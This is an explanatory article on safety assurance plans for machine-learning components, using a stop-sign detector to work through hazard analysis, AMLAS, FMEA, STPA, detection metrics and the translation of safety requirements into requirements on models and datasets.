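# Safety assurance plans for AI systems: finding dataset deficiencies and training defects before deployment

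## What a safety assurance plan is and why it starts before the data are collected

A safety assurance plan sets out what developers will have to show about a system's safety, what evidence they will use, who will produce and check that evidence, and by when. Developers write it when work on the system begins. The practice comes from nuclear power, rail, aviation and defence. It is harder to follow for AI systems because much of their behaviour comes from data, and the data can introduce faults before there is any program to test.

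Suppose developers are training a program to find stop signs in pictures from a car's camera so that the car can brake. They may have collected no pictures at night, some of their labels may be wrong, or the training program may have a bug. The test pictures may also be near copies of the training pictures, which would let a poor detector score well. A careful team can find some of these faults early and with little effort, and others only with a great deal of testing. It may not find a few of them until the car is on the road.

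### Hazards, requirements and the safety case

A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as a car that does not stop at a stop sign. The definition refers to the whole system because a detector that misses a sign can kill someone if it is running in a moving car, but is harmless on a researcher's laptop. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A safety requirement is a testable condition that keeps a hazard acceptably unlikely, such as a limit on the share of stop signs the detector may miss.

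Evidence is any record that supports a claim about safety. Besides test results, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists minutes of review meetings, results of simulated hazard analyses, and reports of incidents in operation.

A safety case is the finished argument, with its evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that this argument holds only while its stated context and assumptions hold. Engineers often draw the argument in goal structuring notation, a standard diagram format in which a top claim branches into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence. Other boxes record the context, assumptions and justifications on which the claims depend.

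Developers use the plan to set out what they will show and the case to present what they have shown. A team that writes only the case, at the end of the work, can pick claims to suit the evidence it has. If the team fixed its claims at the start, missing evidence is a visible gap that somebody has to fill or explain.

According to Paterson and colleagues, engineers have used safety cases in aerospace, rail, defence and nuclear power, and regulations or standards now require them for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control. Safety engineers also turned to safety cases when ordinary software was spreading into safety-related equipment about as fast as machine learning is now.

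### What a plan contains

A safety assurance plan organises fairly standard work. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a usual routine that runs from hazard analysis and risk assessment through safeguards, written requirements and design to testing, maintenance and a documented record of every change. The plan specifies who is responsible for this work, what evidence is required and at what points the work must stop. Sectors arrange the document differently, but it needs at least the parts below.

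| Part of the plan | What the developers write there | For a stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and intended use | What the system does, and its operating domain: the range of conditions in which it has to work | British public roads, day and night, in rain and fog |
| Hazards | States of the whole system that can lead to harm, with their likelihood and severity | The car runs a stop sign; the car brakes suddenly for a sign that is not there |
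| Requirements | Testable conditions on the system, the model and the data | Limits on missed signs and on false detections |
| Evidence to produce | The record that will support each requirement, and the method behind it | Results on pictures that the developers have never seen; a log of where the pictures came from |
| Roles | Who produces each piece of evidence, who checks it and who accepts it | A verification team separate from the team that trains the detector |
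| Gates | Points at which work may go on only if stated evidence exists and a named person accepts it | No large-scale collection until a safety engineer accepts the list of conditions to cover |
| Rules for changes | What the team must repeat after a change to the data, model, vehicle or operating domain | A new camera sends the team back to the data requirements |

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC, 2020), a professional network of engineers, academics and regulators, suggests a table of contents for a "data safety management plan" in its *Data Safety Guidance*. The plan starts with its scope, interfaces and assumptions, and the owners, producers and consumers of the data. It then covers the level of assurance the data need, the categories of data in scope, and any numerical or qualitative targets. The remaining sections cover responsibilities and sign-offs, how the team will justify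 its use of the data, the checks it will run, and the documents it will produce.

The club treats data separately for reasons that have little to do with AI. Its guidance lists many accidents in which data played a part, including the loss of a Soyuz rocket in 2017 because programmers had entered coordinates for the wrong cosmodrome. A machine-learning project needs more than the template, which has no heading for model training or for changes after approval. The club expects teams to use the template alongside a general safety management plan or merge the two. The template dates from 2020. Version 4.0 of the guidance came out in February 2026, according to SCSC's *Data Safety Initiative* page, so a team starting now should work from the newer volumes.

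### How people make a supervised model

The stop-sign detector is a supervised model, which means that it comes from examples with the right answers attached. People first collect pictures and label them: they draw a box around each sign and record what kind of sign it is. This gives a training set of pairs,

$$T = (x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_2), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$$

where each $x$ is a picture and each $y$ its label. Paterson and colleagues describe the task as follows. Some unknown function $f$ links pictures to correct labels, and training is the search for a function $h$ that comes close to it. A single frame of high-definition video has more than six million values, so nobody can write $f$ down by hand. Instead the developers choose a loss function, which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the loss small.

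The developers fit and tune the model on the development data. They compare candidate models on a second set, the internal test data. Once they consider a model ready for release, it is tested on a third set, the verification data, which other people have gathered independently and withheld from the developers. If the model passes, engineers build it into the car.

In conventional engineering, each component has a written specification, and a reviewer can check the code against it. The National Academies point out that a learned component's specification is its set of training examples. That specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible picture, so safety depends on the model giving sensible answers for inputs that lie between the examples. A reviewer could therefore read every line of the training program and still miss a fault. The academies mention a system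 for telling bears from dogs that turned out to treat snow in the background as evidence for a bear.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, makes the same point about the tools of software safety. Checks for errors such as division by zero still work on the programs that train and run a model, but they are poorly suited to finding weaknesses in the trained model itself. He writes the goal of assurance as a contract:

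$$\forall i \in I.\ A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

The output of the system $M$ must satisfy the guarantees $G$ for every input $i$ that satisfies the assumptions $A$ about the operating domain. Developers cannot check this for all inputs on a real road, so they have to infer it from samples. Any failure rate they measure is an approximation, because the true mix of situations on the road is never fully known. The choice of data needs a plan in large part because even a long and careful test can give the wrong answer if the sample does not resemble the road.

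Car makers faced a version of this problem before they had standards for AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) recognised in ISO 21448 that a system that relies on sensors can behave hazardously even without the malfunctions covered by the older standard ISO 26262. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that machine learning shifts the focus of safety work from the implementation to the data and tooling.

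### Dataset deficiencies and training defects

A dataset deficiency is a gap or error in the data that can make the model violate a safety requirement. The term in ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, is "dataset insufficiency". *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples a dataset with only a few pictures of obstacles at close range and one with no night scenes for a car that will drive at night. The second is a deficiency only because the car's operating domain includes the night, and the same dataset might be fine for a shuttle that runs only in daylight.

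A training defect is a fault in the code, objective, settings or starting weights of training that makes the model worse than intended, or different. The objective and the starting weights are both easy to get wrong. Learning algorithms traditionally minimise the average error over the whole dataset, which is the wrong objective if missing a stop sign is far more dangerous than missing a parking sign. In the worked example of Paterson and colleagues, the team saves time by starting from a model once used in an autonomous truck, arguing that the road scenes are similar enough. If they are not, inspecting the new pictures will not reveal the problem.

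Dataset deficiencies and training defects do not cover every source of weakness in an AI model. Mickle and Nelson (2025), in *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, list three causes that the specification gives for such weaknesses: the data, the design and the requirements. If the requirements contain a mistake, a dataset can meet them fully and still be deficient.

### From a missing animal to a car that does not brake

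ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), includes a causal model for tracing such weaknesses to their sources. The testing company UL Solutions illustrates it with an animal on the road in UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence Are Addressed in ISO/PAS* (2025). Step by step, the chain looks like this:

1. Somebody writes the list of objects that the dataset must contain and leaves out animals.
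2. The people who collect and label the pictures follow the list, so the training set has no labelled animals.
3. Training produces a detector that cannot recognise an animal. Nothing bad happens yet.
4. A deer, say, walks onto the road. This is the triggering condition, the circumstance that brings the weakness out.
5. The detector misses the deer or takes it for something else.
6. The car does not brake. This is the hazard, and a collision may follow.

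Burton adds a link between the fifth step and the sixth. Further processing follows the model, such as a plausibility check or a filter that rejects unfamiliar inputs, and an error becomes a safety failure only if this processing does not correct for it. For example, a second sensor might still stop the car. But the problem is easiest to fix at the first step, by adding one line to a document. After that, fixing it requires new pictures, new labels, and another round of training and testing.

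Testing may also fail to expose the mistake. If the testers gather their pictures from the same list, the test set has no animals either, and the detector passes. For this reason the National Academies want the verification team to write its own data requirements. They also suggest having several teams write requirements independently and treating close agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. That seems right, though teams with the same training and habits can overlook the same animal.

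*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds that ISO 21448 defines the terms in this chain circularly: "hazard", "triggering condition" and "functional insufficiency" all depend on "hazardous behaviour", which depends on them. The circularity does not invalidate the sequence of events, but it is a reason to describe each hazard in terms of the vehicle and the harm, without referring to the model, before anyone looks for causes.

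### Why the plan comes first

A deficiency is a mismatch between data and a requirement, so nobody can look for one until the requirement exists. The detector project in Paterson and colleagues is a small example. Its pictures come from Germany, but the car will drive in Britain. Because the team has a written requirement that the data contain only signs found on British roads, it knows it must search the set for irrelevant signs and remove them.

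Some evidence is also impossible to produce afterwards. Once developers have tuned a model on a set of pictures, they can no longer use those pictures as independent verification data. A team cannot train its labellers in advance once they have started work, or reliably reconstruct later why it collected some scenes and skipped others.

Developers cannot know in advance how much data they need, so the National Academies advise them to collect a little data first, train on it, and plot accuracy against the amount of data. Designers can then set a target and estimate the size of the full dataset. "Before the data are collected" therefore means before the main collection, and the plan has to change as the team learns. Hawkins (2025) takes this approach in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, beginning the safety argument for a sign detector as soon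 as the first requirements and a description of the operating domain exist. He expects the team to revise both in response to later design and test work.

### AMLAS, a method in six stages

The University of York's method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), ties this kind of planning to the steps of development. It has six stages:

1. Safety assurance scoping: engineers describe the component, the system around it and its environment, and assign to the component the safety requirements that apply to it.
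2. Requirements assurance: they translate these into requirements on the model's performance and robustness, and justify the translation.
3. Data management assurance: they specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, then create and check the development, internal test and verification data.
4. Model learning assurance: developers train candidate models, log the reasons for their choices, and select one with the help of the internal test data.
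5. Model verification assurance: the chosen model faces the verification data, in a process independent of development, and where practicable a mathematical proof of some of its properties.
6. Model deployment assurance: engineers show that the model still meets the safety requirements inside the finished system.

At each stage the team fills in part of a ready-made argument, so it builds the safety case while developing the model, and it may return to an earlier stage after a bad result. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page links to published applications in satellite detection of wildfires, emergency braking for pedestrians and the treatment of sepsis. Paterson and colleagues designed the method for conventional supervised models and say that large language models are not their main concern.

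AMLAS also assumes, as its designers state, that someone has already identified the right safety requirements for the whole system. ISO/PAS 8800 likewise excludes hazard and risk analysis from its scope and leaves it to the vehicle's engineers. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* objects that the specification assumes error rates have already been worked out for the AI component, and that none exist for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. Whoever writes the plan for such a car has to work out those rates first.

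## From hazards to requirements on the model and its data

Hazards arise from the car and the road, so a team can look for them before it has any images or code. It needs only a description of what the detector is for, how the car uses its output and where the car will drive. Turning those hazards into numerical pass/fail criteria for a model is harder, and a requirement can lose much of its protective value in the process.

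### Finding hazards at the concept stage

Several methods suit this early stage. *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, a supplement to AMLAS for health services, lists six, and most of them rely on guide words or similar prompts. People take each planned output of the system and apply words such as "omission", "commission", "late" and "incorrect" to it. For the stop-sign detector this gives:

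- Omission: there is a stop sign and the detector reports nothing.
- Commission: the detector reports a tree or an advertising board as a stop sign.
- Late: the detector reports the sign when the car can no longer stop comfortably.
- Incorrect: the detector takes a stop sign for a give-way sign, or puts a sign meant for an exit lane on the main carriageway, and the car brakes on a motorway.

According to the healthcare guidance, engineers and safety specialists are unlikely to find the right hazards by themselves, so clinicians should take part. A car project similarly needs people who know road layouts and how other drivers react to a car that stops for no reason.

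Car makers then rate each hazard on the three scales of ISO 26262. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes them. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening, survival uncertain), exposure, the likelihood of the situation, from E1 to E4, and controllability from C0 to C3 (a driver could hardly prevent the harm). A lookup table turns the three ratings into an integrity level from A to D, or into "QM" if ordinary quality management is enough. A self-driving car that runs a stop sign might get S3, E4 and C3, which gives level D, the strictest. If the car met stop signs rarely enough for E2, the same hazard would get level B.

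A QM rating is a poor reason to leave a learned component out of the plan. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed a hands-off driving feature in which a perception model classifies whether the road is suitable. They rated the feature's unintended activation QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. However, if the model wrongly classifies a road as suitable, drivers may let go of the wheel where they still have to steer. The severity (S2) and controllability (C2) of that situation were high enough for ISO 21448 to require a further assessment of the remaining risk.

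### Failure modes and effects analysis

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a team records how each part of a system or step of a process could fail, why, and with what effect. The analysis yields little if it treats the finished detector as one part. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out that the faults in a learned component may be specific to machine learning, but they all cause the same kind of failure, an incorrect output for some input.

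Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, apply the method to the process that produces the model. They divide it into eleven steps, from collecting requests for data to analysing feedback from the field, and list typical failures and countermeasures for each. The team scores every failure for severity, occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the scores into a risk priority number. Here is one line for the stop-sign detector, with invented scores:

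| Step | Failure mode | Cause | Effect on the car | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority | Action and owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data requests | Request is incomplete (guide word "missing") | The list of conditions omits signs half hidden by leaves | Detector misses such signs; car enters the junction | 10 | 4 | 7 | 280 | Road engineers review the list before collection; data lead |

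The detection score is as high as 7 because the testers may work from the same list, as in the animal example. If a separate team writes its own list for the verification data, the score might drop to 3 and the priority number to 120.

The detection scale must give high scores to failures that are hard to catch. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) avoids confusion by scoring "lack of detectability". *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes a scale from least to most likely to be detected, and multiplying those scores unchanged would move easily caught failures to the top of the list.

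Even with the scale the right way round, the product can mislead. A nuisance with severity 3 that is frequent and hard to notice (10 for each) scores 300 and outranks the hidden stop sign. A team should therefore read the severity column on its own before sorting by the product. The scores are also guesses at this stage. The medical paper bases occurrence scores on frequencies, from below 0.01% to above 5%, but nobody has them for a detector that does not exist yet.

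Some of the ready-made countermeasures from Schmitt and colleagues do not address the failures they are meant to prevent. For example, they suggest automated tuning of settings to guard against choosing the wrong algorithm, but this may only improve the settings of the wrong algorithm. The first version of their method also began with data requests, even though that step depends on knowing the hazards. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) adds a "Step Zero" for defining the problem and analysing hazards of the whole system. It also replaces the traditional scoring criteria, which had proved ambiguous for machine learning.

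### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Accidents can happen although every part works as specified. Leveson, in *STPA Handbook*, presents systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) as a method that covers unsafe interactions between parts as well as failures, and that a team can start during early concept work. It has four steps:

1. The team names the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, and draws the boundary of the system.
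2. It draws the control structure: who or what controls which process, by which actions, and with what feedback.
3. It looks for unsafe control actions. Thomas (2013) gives four types: a necessary command does not come, an unsafe one does, a command comes too early or too late, or it stops too soon or lasts too long.
4. It works out loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act in that way.

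For the stop-sign car, the controller is the decision component that operates the brakes, and the detector supplies part of its feedback. One line of the analysis could read:

| Control action | Type of error | Unsafe control action | Loss scenario | Resulting constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake for a stop sign | Command does not come | The car approaches a stop sign and the decision component does not brake | The detector found the sign, but the object database was full and discarded it | The database must keep every stop sign on the planned path until the car has stopped for it |

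The scenario is plausible because the object database in the system that Paterson and colleagues describe has limited capacity and has to merge and discard objects. An FMEA of the detector would probably miss the problem, since the detector worked. According to Thomas, accidents often occur when a controller's internal model of the process is wrong, and in this case the model lacks a sign that the camera captured.

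*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as working backwards from harms to requirements, and then to controllers that enforce them. If the team adds a controller, such as a map that warns of known stop signs, it repeats the analysis with the new structure. Both methods depend on the team's imagination, and neither determines how many missed signs are acceptable.

### AMLAS stage 1: from a hazard to three numbers

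That figure has to come from a judgement about acceptable risk. Paterson and colleagues suggest starting with the number of stop signs that a car may miss in 1,000 miles, set for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing by the number of signs on those miles gives the acceptable probability of missing any one of them:

$$p_{\text{sign}} = \frac{\text{permitted misses per 1,000 miles}}{\text{stop signs met per 1,000 miles}}$$

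Suppose the limit is one missed stop sign in 100,000 miles, or 0.01 per 1,000 miles, and the car meets 20 stop signs every 1,000 miles. Then the allowed miss rate per sign is $p_{\text{sign}} = 0.01/20 = 0.0005$, or one sign in 2,000.

The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the engineers next decide how many of those frames need a detection for the car to respond. They also work out how far from the sign the detections must begin, given the car's top speed and its braking in bad conditions. Paterson and colleagues arrive at three safety requirements for the detector:

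- Detection (SR1): it finds a stop sign on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which there is one within 80 metres.
- False detection (SR2): where there is no stop sign, the probability that it reports one is below 1% in each frame.
- Position (SR3): it places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

They name the inputs to this calculation but give no values, so a reader cannot recompute the 95%. The 80 metres is easier to check. A car at speed $v$ that slows at a rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. With gentle braking at 3 m/s², a car needs 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h, plus 14 metres for each second before the brakes act. Braking alone takes 120 metres from 60 mph, the limit on many British country roads. Eighty metres is therefore enough in town but too short for a comfortable stop on a fast road, so the requirement needs to state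 a maximum speed.

### What 95% of frames leaves open

At 50 km/h a car covers 80 metres in about 5.8 seconds. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records about 173 frames in that time. If the detector missed each frame with probability 5%, independently of the others, the chance of missing all 173 would be $0.05^{173}$, or about $10^{-225}$, so in practice no car would ever overlook a sign completely.

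Errors in successive frames are not independent, though. A branch that hides half the sign in one frame still hides it a thirtieth of a second later. Let $q$ be the share of signs that the detector never finds and $r$ the share of frames it misses for all other signs. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, then

$$\text{share of frames missed} = q + (1-q)\,r$$

and many combinations of $q$ and $r$ give 5%:

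| How the misses fall | Frames with a detection | Signs never detected |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in every frame | 95% | Practically none |
| 2% of signs never found, 3.1% of frames missed for the rest | 95% | 1 in 50 |
| All misses on the same signs | 95% | 1 in 20 |

One in 20 is a hundred times the limit of one in 2,000 from the example above. It helps somewhat that the car is approaching, because a sign too small at 80 metres may be large enough at 40. But by then even a car at 50 km/h has little room for a gentle stop.

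The wording of the requirement also matters. In the journal paper, the detector has to find "any stop sign" in 95% of frames. A tester could apply this to each sign separately, so a sign that the detector never finds would break the requirement. Hawkins writes "stop signs" in his report for BSI, the British standards body, and a tester would more naturally pool all the frames. It would be safer to write the requirement for whole approaches to a sign, so that on at least 99.95% of them, say, the detector must find the sign in enough frames before the car is 50 metres away. Testing that takes many different signs, and extra frames of the same sign add very little.

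In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) limit how long a lane detector's errors may last. The error in the car's sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, and the detector must not go 94 or more frames in a row without reporting a lane marking. These limits are closer to the hazard than an average over frames, since a car drifts out of its lane only if the error persists.

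However, the paper still appears to treat frames as independent when it uses the 94-frame limit to derive a maximum probability of 0.798 for a frame without a detection. Raising 0.798 to the 94th power gives about $6 \times 10^{-10}$, the failure probability that the paper uses elsewhere. The paper assumes that persistent errors grow by a factor of 1.05 from frame to frame and calculates a required accuracy of 0.973. It then settles on 0.889, citing other safeguards in the car and offline test results. The lower figure allows about four times as many errors, and a safety case would have to show that those safeguards make up the difference.

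### Two wordings of the false-detection requirement

Paterson and colleagues require the probability of a false stop sign to be below 1% in each frame. In Hawkins's version the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". He presumably means the same thing, but the sentence has at least three readings:

- The detector must report nothing in more than 99% of frames without a sign. This matches the journal paper.
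- The detector must not have a false-detection probability above 99%. A detector that sees a phantom sign in half of all empty frames would comply.
- The detector must not report a false sign with a confidence score above 99%. This puts no limit on false signs with a score of 98%.

A test team that picked the second or third reading could pass a detector that makes the car brake constantly, so the plan should use the journal's wording.

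Even the journal's 1% is lenient by itself, because at 30 frames a second it allows more than 1,000 false detections an hour. If the car brakes only after three detections in a row, and errors are independent, the rate falls to $0.01^3$, or one in a million frames, which is about one false alarm in nine hours of driving. But an advertising board that looks like a stop sign will cause false detections in many consecutive frames, and requiring three in a row then gives almost no protection. As with missed signs, the requirement should count events on the road as well as frames.

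### AMLAS stage 2: how to score a detector

In stage 2 the engineers translate the three requirements into quantities that developers can measure on labelled pictures. For each object it finds, a detector draws a box, names a class and gives a confidence score. The tester compares the predicted box $A$ with the labelled box $B$ by their intersection over union, the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

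$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes 0. A detection counts as correct if the class is right and the IoU reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.5. With $TP$ correct detections, $FP$ false detections and $FN$ missed signs,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. If developers accept boxes with lower confidence scores, recall rises but precision tends to fall. Average precision for one class is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall at every confidence threshold. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these values over all classes.

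Paterson and colleagues set two requirements on the model. The mean average precision for detecting a stop sign must be at least 0.90 (MLR1), and the model must keep to this over the expected range of six features of the road scene (MLR2):

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
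| Obscuration of the sign | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

The words "for detecting a stop sign" are essential because Hawkins's dataset has 43 classes of sign, and a detector that was perfect on the other 42 but never found a stop sign would still average 0.977. The 0.90 also has to hold for each condition separately. If 50 out of 1,000 test pictures show heavy fog, a detector that finds every sign outside the fog and none inside it can still reach 0.95 overall.

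### Does one score protect three requirements?

Paterson and colleagues treat mean average precision as a weighted combination of detection, false detection and position. A good result on one can therefore compensate for a bad result on another. It is not hard to construct detectors that pass at 0.90 and break each of the safety requirements:

| Safety requirement | A detector that passes and violates it | A more direct measure |
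|---|---|---|
| Detection in 95% of frames | It finds 900 of 1,000 signs without a single false detection and never finds the other 100. Average precision is 0.90 and recall 90%. | Recall at the confidence threshold used in the car, by distance, with a limit on signs missed altogether |
| False detections below 1% per frame | It finds all 1,000 signs, but also reports a sign in 5 of the 100 test pictures that have none. Average precision is at least 0.97 and the false-detection rate 5%. | False detections per frame and per hour on long stretches of road without stop signs |
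| Position within 1.2 metres | Its boxes overlap the labels enough to count as correct, but the distances calculated from them are many metres out. | Error in metres against surveyed positions |

The position requirement is the hardest to translate into a requirement on the model, because the detector's score, IoU, measures overlap in a two-dimensional image. Suppose the car estimates distance from the size of the box. A box with the right centre and half the right area has an IoU of 0.5, and it would place a sign 80 metres away at 113 metres. Staying within 1.2 metres requires an IoU of about 0.97 at 80 metres but only about 0.80 at 10 metres, so no single IoU threshold can represent the requirement at every distance.

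Paterson and colleagues see that the threshold needs a justification. They propose to calculate distances from the video images and show that an IoU that violates the limit on mean average precision also violates the position requirement. Hawkins proposes the same check. Unfortunately it runs in the wrong direction. The safety argument needs

$$\text{MLR1} \Rightarrow \text{SR1} \wedge \text{SR2} \wedge \text{SR3}$$

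so that a model which passes the test is also safe enough. Showing that every model that fails MLR1 also fails SR3 establishes only that good positioning implies a good score. A model could still pass MLR1 and misplace its signs.

In the York group's original guidance, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) caution that a system can meet its acceptance criteria on a single measure and still behave in unintended ways. They add that some errors are more serious than others. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is worse than reading it as 30 mph. The 2025 paper repeats that a single threshold is rarely enough, but still sets one. The team partly addresses this problem later by comparing candidate models separately on missed and false signs.

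Shahbeigi and colleagues, several of whom also worked on AMLAS, set separate limits on their lane detector's recall (above 0.910), precision (above 0.995) and position error. This is a better pattern for a plan, but the position limit contains a mistake. It requires a mean squared error below 0.66 metres, although squared error is measured in square metres. A mean squared error of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres the car can tolerate.

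Under AMLAS, a team can validate such requirements before training by having domain experts review them or by simulating a system that meets them. Simulation seems particularly useful here because the team can program a fake detector that is as bad as the requirements permit, with all its misses on the same signs and its false detections in long runs, and check whether the simulated car still stops when it should.

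### A medical contrast

In cancer screening, the balance between missed cases and false alarms is a safety requirement. Hawkins and colleagues suggest specifying rates of true and false positives that take account of how well human experts perform and how closely clinicians check the result. Doctors call the true positive rate, or recall, "sensitivity", and "specificity" is the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears.

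Take 10,000 people of whom 60 have cancer, and two settings of the same program, again with invented figures:

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about raising alarms | 90% | 95% | 6 | 497 |
| Quick to raise alarms | 95% | 88% | 3 | 1,193 |

The second setting finds three more cancers but also leads to 696 more healthy people being called back for further tests. Whether that is safer depends on what those tests involve and whether the clinic has the staff to do them promptly. *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* accepts that no single balance is best and asks manufacturers to justify theirs for the particular clinical use. It also warns that a high overall score may be weak evidence of performance on rare variants of a disease if the dataset has few examples of them.

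With the first setting, only about one alarm in ten is a real cancer, although the program clears 95% of healthy people. Precision depends heavily on how common the condition is in the test set, so the stop-sign detector can keep a high precision when almost every test picture contains a sign. The car has the advantage of getting many frames of each sign, while a patient may have only one scan. But a false detection of a stop sign can cause a collision within seconds, before anybody can check it.

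### Five requirements on the data

The model learns from examples, so the requirements on the model have to become requirements on the dataset. AMLAS groups these under four properties. Relevance is the match between the data and the intended setting, and accuracy covers collection, processing and labels. Balance concerns the number of examples in each class, and completeness the coverage of conditions. Paterson and colleagues write five requirements:

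| Property | Requirement on the stop-sign dataset |
|---|---|
| Relevance | DR1: the pictures are sufficiently representative of those from the car's own camera |
| Relevance | DR2: all road signs in the pictures are signs found on UK roads |
| Accuracy | DR3: each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it |
| Balance | DR4: there are equally many samples of each road sign in the Highway Code |
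| Completeness | DR5: there are samples for each viable combination of the six features |

The requirements as written have several gaps. DR3 doesn't limit the size of a box, so a box around the entire picture satisfies it. Hawkins and colleagues give a stricter rule for pedestrians, in which a box may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that contains the whole person. That rule applies to the detector's output, but it would work for labels too.

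DR4 covers only the balance between classes of sign, so all the stop signs could come from one city. The guidance illustrates this problem with DeepMind's model for predicting acute kidney failure, whose training data came mostly from men (93.6%). It recommends balancing features that matter in use as well as classes. Equal numbers may also be the wrong aim when some signs matter far more for safety than others.

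DR5 soon requires a lot of data, because the six features have $4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}728$ combinations. Hawkins's dataset has about 52,000 pictures in 43 classes, or some 1,200 per class if they were evenly spread, so it could not supply even one picture of a stop sign for every combination. Some combinations will be impossible on a real road, and DR5 excludes these by requiring only "viable" ones. The team therefore has to list which combinations it excludes and why. Otherwise, it may come to treat only the combinations already in its data as viable.

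Comparing the data requirements with the three safety requirements reveals further gaps. The detector must detect signs up to 80 metres away, but distance is not among the six features, so a dataset could satisfy DR2 to DR5 even if every sign were photographed from 15 metres. Only the phrase "sufficiently representative" in DR1 would rule out such a dataset, and nobody can test for that until the plan defines it. The data requirements also don't require pictures of roads without stop signs, or of the trees and advertising boards that might cause a false detection. They don't require positions measured in metres, which a tester needs to check the 1.2 metre requirement, or unbroken sequences of frames, which would show whether errors persist. A team could close these gaps by adding four lines to the plan before data collection starts.

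The list of features is itself an assumption about which conditions matter. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, make such assumptions explicit with an older formula from requirements engineering:

$$D, S \models R$$

Under the domain assumptions $D$, a system that meets the specification $S$ must satisfy the requirement $R$. One study varied pedestrians, clothing, crossing directions and weather in a driving simulator to find cases in which a car with a learned pedestrian detector failed to brake. The failures involved children, who appear small in the picture; people crossing from left to right; and bad weather. A list of weather and lighting conditions would have included only the bad weather.

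After a failure of this kind, the developers can improve the detector, rewrite the requirement, or narrow the domain, for instance by keeping the car off the road in extreme fog. If they narrow the domain, the car needs a way to recognise such fog, which adds another hazard to analyse. Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim that their search finds every failure, because it covers only the conditions someone has thought to include. They add conditions as failures turn up, and a plan should allow for such additions too.

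## Finding what the dataset leaves out

Once a team has written requirements for its data, it can check the dataset against them to find missing pictures. If the requirements omit a condition, that gap is harder to find because counting the pictures won't reveal it. ISO/PAS 8800 spreads the search for both kinds of gap over a dataset life cycle that begins before anyone takes a picture.

### The dataset life cycle

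ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), sets out six stages for a dataset: requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. A safety analysis accompanies the first three.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | A gap the team can find there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Safety requirements on the model; the operating domain | Requirements on the dataset | The car will drive at night, but no data requirement mentions it |
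| Design | Dataset requirements | A plan for cameras, routes, synthetic data and metadata (records of time, place and weather for each picture) | The chosen camera records too little in the dark |
| Implementation | The plan | Collected, generated and labelled pictures | There was no fog in the weeks of collection |
| Safety analysis | Drafts from the three stages above | Possible gaps, their causes and countermeasures | A filter for blurred pictures also discards signs in heavy rain |
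| Verification | The dataset and its written requirements | A pass or fail for each requirement | Too few stop signs in heavy rain |
| Validation | The dataset and its intended use | Evidence that the data suit the real task | The data meet every requirement, but the requirements leave out animals |
| Maintenance | Data from cars in use | Revised requirements and a new version of the dataset | Electric scooters have become common |

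Gaps in the first two stages take little work to close. *Dataset Insufficiencies in ADAS*, an article by Visage Technologies, which sells computer-vision development, cites an estimate that one sensor-equipped car can produce up to 40 terabytes of raw data in a day. If the team finds out after the collection that the camera is unsuitable, it has to repeat the driving, storage, selection and labelling. The article also describes a collection plan that favours motorways because the kilometres add up quickly there. Comparing that plan with the operating domain shows that it neglects car parks and urban junctions.

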